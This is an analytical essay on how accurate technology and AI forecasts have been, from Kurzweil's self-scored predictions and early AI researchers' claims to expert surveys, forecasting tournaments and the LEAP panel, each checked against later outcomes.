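The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts show how far scores for one person can differ. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later decades. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because they were only a few years away, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the 1999 book.

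In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, organised an outside check of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine people did so, and that a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia rated the predictions less favourably.

| Who scored | What they scored | Share counted as right |
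|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94%, including "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86%, including "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

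Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are scores for different sets of predictions, though people often compare them as if the sets were the same. Luu does this himself in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), where he scores a prominent AI sceptic. The 59 predictions behind Luu's 7% came from a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%, and many of them were for 2019. Armstrong's volunteers provide a much fairer comparison, because they judged the same book's predictions for the same year as Kurzweil did. Their 42% is about half of what Kurzweil gave himself.

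Other futurists have also rated their own forecasts highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines judged 66% of his group's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct.

The way a text is divided into predictions can change its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50%. Treated as one prediction, the sentence would have scored zero. Related predictions also tend to succeed or fail together, so 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

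A forecaster's score also depends on how the ratings are averaged. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Karnofsky reported that 12% were true, which was the share of all individual ratings that were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". Luu's test is very demanding, because a statement that 25 volunteers call true and the other 9 can't decide on would round to "weakly true".

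Kurzweil's typical mistake was to expect exponential growth nearly everywhere, including where it wasn't happening, which is the opposite of exponential growth bias. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found an actual increase of about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil's successes on Luu's list were mostly safe predictions, such as that the world economy would not collapse, so he deserves little extra credit for boldness.

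### One prediction, several verdicts

Kurzweil also predicted telephones that would let people talk to each other in different languages. In defence of this prediction for 2009, he wrote that he had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008, and that apps translating between English and Spanish or Arabic came out in 2009. Luu marked a similar prediction for the early 2000s as wrong, because the technology was "basically hopeless" even in 2010. The verdict depends on what the scorer requires:

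| What counts as success | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A prototype exists by the end of 2009 | Right |
| A product is available by the end of 2009 | Right |
| It works well enough for ordinary conversation by the end of 2009 | Wrong |
| It works well enough for ordinary conversation by the end of 2019 | Arguably right |

Luu's verdicts show how much the date matters. One prediction on his list was that people would routinely use translating machines in conversation by 2019. He marked it correct but called it almost meaningless.

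Counting a forecast as correct because a prototype existed by the predicted date is far too lenient. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 was "not completely wrong", because a few experimental ones existed. Experimental versions of most inventions appear years before anyone can buy them, so a futurist scored this way would rarely be marked wrong.

Luu is sometimes too strict, and not always consistent. He usually holds Kurzweil to the exact words, but he rejected a prediction about computers that make art and music by 2019 partly because it wasn't true "in spirit", while allowing that it was arguably true technically. Computers now produce both in enormous quantities, so the prediction looks a few years early rather than wrong. That is a small error for somebody asking what the future will contain, but it can determine whether somebody should believe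 that a change will come "soon".

### From named inventions to epochal claims

These records give a rough starting point for judging predictions of particular inventions. A reasonable first estimate of the chance that a named device will exist in twenty or thirty years, as predicted, is between a third and a half, or higher if the device involves computing. The estimate should be much lower if the prediction must also be accurate about the date or how widely people use the device.

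The same figures don't apply to a claim that AI will transform everything. Even a correct forecast about a technology can lead to a wrong forecast about its effects. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He predicted this even though he also expected mobile phones to spread faster than they did.

Claims of total transformation are also often too heavily qualified to score. In 1969 the futurist Jacque Fresco wrote that automation could probably give every American $100,000 a year for very little work within ten years, if the country launched a crash programme. He added that it probably wouldn't happen so quickly. The country never launched the programme, so his forecast can't be tested.

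These collections also contain too few such claims to give a useful estimate of how often they come true. Suppose a researcher found five clear, dated predictions of an epochal change, and all five had failed. If such predictions came true 45% of the time, all five would still fail about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five failures would make a high success rate unlikely, but the researcher couldn't use them to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 20%.

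The scorings measure something like precision, the share of predicted inventions that arrived, but not recall, the share of important inventions that somebody had predicted. A forecaster who listed ten modest inventions and got them all right would score 100%, even if the list left out the most important invention of the period.

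## Predictions about AI from 1956 to the mid-2010s

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the field began, and every early date they gave passed without it. Critics often cite this record as a reason to dismiss today's claims. These predictions are a closer comparison than those about human hibernation or mining with nuclear explosives, because they were about the same technology. But people have exaggerated many of the famous predictions when retelling them, so the exact wording matters.

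### The famous claims

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted ten people to spend two months of 1956 on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on one or more of these problems, though people often say they expected to solve AI in one summer. Their bigger mistake was to think that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than of computing power. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory.

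In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, that made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them in full. Simon made other well-known predictions in the following decade, as did Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, and the mathematician I. J. Good.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
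|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: "a significant advance" on at least one problem | 1956 | Arguably right, since Newell and Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules forbid it | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
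| Simon and Newell: a computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Not by 1967, and critics still disagree |
| Simon and Newell: most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Wrong |
| Simon, 1960: in twenty years or less, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Wrong, and still not true in 2026 |
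| Good, 1965: an "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967: "within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Did not happen by then |

The 1996 date is when a computer program solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s. Sullivan, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, counts this result towards the theorem prediction, though people had chosen the problem.

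In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. That assessment is far too generous, because none came true within ten years and the chess prediction took forty. Still, he and Newell had correctly named some things that computers would eventually do, at a time when the best programs played mediocre chess.

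Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon expected people to keep plenty of jobs, although his 1960 prediction, usually quoted from a 1965 book, sounds like a forecast of mass unemployment. Simon thought people would do the work in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But people can keep such jobs even if machines are able to do everything, so the context softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

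Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. He thought such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". According to Muehlhauser, Good expected in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would arrive in about 1979. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 as about 1994, give or take ten years.

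Good's predictions about how the machine would work were much more accurate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that learned through reward and punishment and handled ordinary language very well. This describes today's language models fairly well, although he also suggested linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters.

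### The quotation that Minsky denied

The most extreme prediction of the period is probably unreliable. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers supposedly found this optimistic and suggested fifteen years.

Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and later called it made up. Bert Raphael, who had worked on Shakey, the robot in the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have said something similar, but the quotation is not reliable evidence of what he believed. Minsky, who died in 2016, did make bold forecasts. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence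 "within our lifetime".

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early sceptic, compared claims about AI with the results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. A prominent scientist had praised a computer's geometry proof as new, but it dated from about 300 AD. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Dreyfus saw the same pattern each time, with early success leading to confident predictions and then to unexpected difficulties.

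Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. Programs of the time followed explicit rules and searched through lists of possibilities, whereas people notice things at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity until the context resolves it. He concluded that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only model was the human brain.

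Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s and about the disappointment that followed. In 1966 an official committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific texts, and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. But he was too pessimistic about chess. He wrote that no program could play even at amateur level, and in 1967 one beat him. His claim about hardware, if read literally, was also wrong, since language models handle ambiguity and context on digital chips. Muehlhauser reads him more charitably as meaning digital computers with the programs of his day. On that reading he did very well, because the systems that eventually succeeded were neural networks, which learn from examples.

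Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) conclude in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that a careful reader in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus. The organisers had built computers and programs, had seen what worked, and had divided their problem sensibly into parts, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in the field.

In a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, the British mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI had delivered much less than its supporters had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves by each player means considering about 1.8 billion sequences (35^6). The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

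Lighthill judged the previous twenty years fairly, but the combinatorial explosion was less of a barrier than he suggested. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, report that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, discarded all but perhaps four or five moves at each step. With five, looking six moves ahead means only 15,625 sequences. Seirawan, a grandmaster, still underestimated the machine in 1997, expecting Kasparov to win easily.

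Scepticism also held back useful research. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for research on neural networks fell to almost nothing. Today's leading AI systems use much larger networks developed from those simple ones.

### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that even then the most quoted researchers weren't typical. Most early papers gave no forecast at all. This record doesn't fit the common view that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within about twenty years.

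Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth project, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 discussion, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, more optimistic about AI. Pierce, who died in 2002, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

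The earliest known survey is from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how soon computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The deadlines of the two more optimistic groups passed in 1992 and 2022, but the largest group may still be right. Most of these experts did not expect human-level AI within a generation, even near the end of the most enthusiastic period in the field's early history.

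After about 1973, experts rarely discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A later search for published predictions found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. A second boom in the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One such system saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of this boom, to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high.

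So the field learned from its early failures, and the claim that AI has always been hyped is wrong for about twenty years of its history. Muehlhauser guesses that with under 15 hours of study he might have believed the optimists of the 1960s, and that with more than 40 he would probably have agreed with Shannon. He admits he can't be sure, because he knows what happened next.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

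Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known attempt to study such predictions in bulk. It draws on 257 statements about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had commissioned the collection.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" became 2032. If a prediction gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He left dates for slightly weaker or much stronger AI unchanged and used his judgement on vague phrases such as "during this century".

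The predictions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding dates later than 2100. The most common prediction, made by 21 of 62 supposed experts and 13 of 33 supposed non-experts, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

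A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes the work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them soon. The data can't show that anyone chose a date for this reason, and about two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The data do count against another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of 55 predictors whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

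The similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so few of the failures could have been long-range forecasts.

### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was justified. Their "experts" were people who relied on expert opinion, often their own, and their "non-experts" included experts who had given other reasons. Good and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the magazine journalist, was classed as an expert.

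Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date for AI was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside these fields, although only six outsiders remained. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI's pioneers therefore seem to have been unusually optimistic.

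The groups clearly differ, but that doesn't show which one knows more. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* explains that a field can end up too optimistic even if people's guesses are right on average, because those who happen to guess an early date are more likely to join it. People who volunteer a prediction in public also seem to give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

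Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI poorly. He argued that experts still disagreed widely, many predictions had failed, and there were psychological reasons to expect bad judgement. His argument is fair, but the sample limits how far anyone can generalise. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned-up predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists or a single series of interviews.

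### Why experience helps so little

Armstrong and Sotala also make a psychological argument, independent of the spreadsheet, based on research into when experts judge well. That research found that the nature of the task matters most. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can divide it into parts and, above all, when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can correct a bad habit after a few months. A researcher who predicts AGI in twenty years may have to wait decades to find out whether the prediction was right, and then has only one result to learn from.

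Building AI systems gives researchers feedback mostly about what works now, and little about how many unsolved problems remain. They could improve their forecasts by breaking them into steps and testing themselves on nearer-term predictions, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many relied on gut feeling.

They also distinguish grind, which is progress through steady work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, as with improvements in computer chips. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age hinted that a solution probably wasn't close. The proof that Williams reported came 14 years later, in November 2026. Whether AGI needs only grind is one of the main disagreements among forecasters.

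### Wrong before, so wrong now?

The failed predictions are good evidence that researchers can't predict by intuition when human-level AI will arrive. They are much weaker evidence that it isn't close. Suppose people say "twenty years" every year from 1960 onwards, and human-level AI arrives in 2035. Forecasts made before 2015 gave a date that was too early, those made in 2015 were exactly right, and later ones gave a date that was too late. The forecast was the same every year, so people couldn't judge from its past failures how close human-level AI was.

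By 1990, Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would become world chess champion was 23 years overdue. A computer beat the world champion seven years later, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the delay that the champion was safe for decades.

Conversable Economist concluded more cautiously in 2020 that overoptimism in 1957 doesn't prove that present optimism is unfounded, but suggests that the most expert people may be too excited to see the difficulties. This is a good reason to discount their confidence, but how much should depend on their evidence, which has changed a great deal since then. In 1957, Simon was extrapolating from programs that solved small, carefully chosen problems, and he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

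The results of 2025 and 2026 weaken the argument from past failure because they include progress on the obstacles that sceptics named. Dreyfus pointed to ambiguous language, context and pattern recognition, and AI systems now handle all three well enough for everyday use. AI has also proved theorems far more important than any that Simon and Newell could have hoped for by 1967. A growing number of advances have arrived, though decades late, so it is no longer accurate to say that AI never delivers.

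These results don't show that the old dates were right or that the remaining steps are small. Machines still can't do "any work that a man can do", as Simon predicted they would, and none of the six models in Hong's test of real office tasks met the standard for an employee. Early researchers typically assumed that the next problems would be about as easy as the ones they had just solved, and people can make the same mistake with much better machines. Seventy years of missed dates therefore justify a wide range of possible dates for AGI, including some that are soon.

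## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress, scored against results

Armstrong and Sotala collected predictions that people had volunteered, most of them for dates too distant to check. Since 2016, researchers have asked defined groups the same questions about AI, and enough time has passed to score many of the answers. The groups include AI researchers, economists, the general public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

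### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

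*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three surveys. Each year is the one by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Even in 2023, the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. They should be nearly the same, because a machine that does every task in a job better and more cheaply can do the job. The wording also changed the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

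Grace and her colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. People answering about occupations may have given later dates because they had just thought about hard cases, including truck drivers, surgeons, and a job they had named as likely to be among the last to be automated.

A second change of wording mattered almost as much. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set period, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023, the 50% date for tasks was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. The researchers also asked people how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years.

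Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that most respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. Many worked on narrow problems such as computer vision or robot arms. That seems right, and it makes the single date that newspapers quote much less reliable than a sample of 2,778 makes it look. A larger sample makes the average answer more precise, but it doesn't stop people's answers from changing with how the question is asked.

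To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve choices that others could reasonably make differently. Low response rates are another worry. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that only 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 took part, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract optimists. Grace and her colleagues checked for this in the later surveys and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

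### Which milestones came early and which came late

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded them in 2023. Of those in the 2016 survey that he could score, six came earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. AI missed the forecast dates for folding laundry and for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

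The 2022 survey repeated the questions with the same wording, and its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. Three had been met before the survey began. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met another five milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

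By 2023, milestones could have arrived early but not late, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The fact that none came late is therefore weak evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The eight milestones that arrived before the dates to which forecasters gave a 10% chance are stronger evidence, since a well-calibrated group would expect about three out of 32 to arrive that early. But one system produced five of the eight, so they aren't eight independent mistakes.

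The researchers were also poor at guessing the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks. The correlation between their predicted times and the actual times was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected AI to be able to do first.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever they are asked. Doing this perfectly would move their dates six years later over the six years between surveys, while sticking to their original dates would mean no move at all. The median move was three years. Somebody who always gives the same number is likely to be right at some point by luck, which may partly explain the 2016 group's good score.

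### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

One milestone in the 2023 survey was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast was 27 years, the longest for any task on the list, according to an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The forecast for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 22 years. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers for a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

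In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed at a point in a finite time. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them contributed no expertise in the subject. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours checking the proof by computer, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI solved or helped people solve within a few months.

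Researchers with a median date 30 years away could still have thought an early solution possible. If one of them gave the problem the same chance every year until it was solved, they would have given about a 4% chance to a solution within the first 21 months, as happened (1 − 0.5^(1.75/30)).

The surprise may have been even bigger. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year of trying. If the 2024 survey used the same definition, the task had become feasible by about autumn 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered.

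### Steinhardt's contest

The respondents to these surveys knew AI but had no particular skill in forecasting, and nobody paid them for being right. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the opposite arrangement. He offered prize money to experienced forecasters on a commercial forecasting site for predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks. He compared the first results with the forecasts in 2022:

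| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even their forecasts rather aggressive when he first saw them. The forecasters badly underestimated progress on the two benchmarks where large language models were improving fast. They did reasonably well on the other two, and their forecast for one of these, altered images, was slightly too high.

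### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger test, began the next year with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts, debated them with each other and could then revise them. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

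Both groups again underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

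The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the questions weren't independent, and the combined ratio overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI better.

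The climate questions are another reason for doubt, because both superforecasters and experts expected much more progress in climate technology than there was, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. People who know a technology well seem to expect more of it than outsiders do, which helped the experts' accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate.

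Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change does well on such questions but would miss an epochal change. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

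The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve more trust, but accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with how likely a person thought human extinction or other catastrophes were by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

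AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often such events had happened before, but the margin was about 30% smaller on AI questions than on questions in general. This may only mean that these 56 questions were harder than usual.

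### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, puts new questions to the same people every month and is due to run until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the experts' forecasts hardly differed by profession, but individual experts disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

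The panel's first report misreported one of its best-known results. It said experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. But the survey had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to the world, not how likely each scenario was.

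Those are very different numbers. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose something slower would answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that most of the panel will find progress rapid. A scenario can also be the "closest match" without coming true in every detail. Readers on an online forum noticed both problems in November 2025, and the institute promptly corrected the report, but summaries with the old wording are still around.

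The panel's widely quoted median year for AGI, 2050, is also easy to misread, because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until some years later.

### What the panel expected and what happened

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. He isn't a neutral judge, since he published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the forecasts were written down in advance, and he judged that his own had underestimated the pace of progress.

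| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, measured in human working time | Median expert in spring 2026: 3.4 hours at the end of the year | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
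| Share of work tasks done with the help of AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: about 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Large effects on economic output and employment by now | Most forecasters: none | None |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and rests on very few problems. According to a note under the post, the test set had 15 problems, and the new model solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert's forecast was still far too low, but the rise from 7% to 33% sounds larger than it is, because it means solving five problems instead of one.

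Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, modestly underestimated its use and revenue, and were accurate about the wider economy. With older technologies such as the aeroplane and nuclear power, people were also surprised by what became possible and then had to wait for its effects. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Company leaders were the main exception, and he thinks their six-month forecasts did well if given six to 18 months to come true.

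Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so he guessed something in between. He also misread low scores, an example of exponential growth bias in someone who knows the subject well. Early in a growth curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is better treated as a doubling than as a gain of two points. The same step from 10% leads to 20%, but a forecaster who thinks in points expects 12%.

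### Higher ratings on the Richter scale

The panel's most direct evidence on epochal claims comes from asking where AI will stand on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040. It asked this in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
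| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters raised their ratings the most, nearly catching up with the experts, while the public's ratings hardly changed. The superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7 (a technology of the decade) in 2025 to level 8 (a technology of the century) in 2026.

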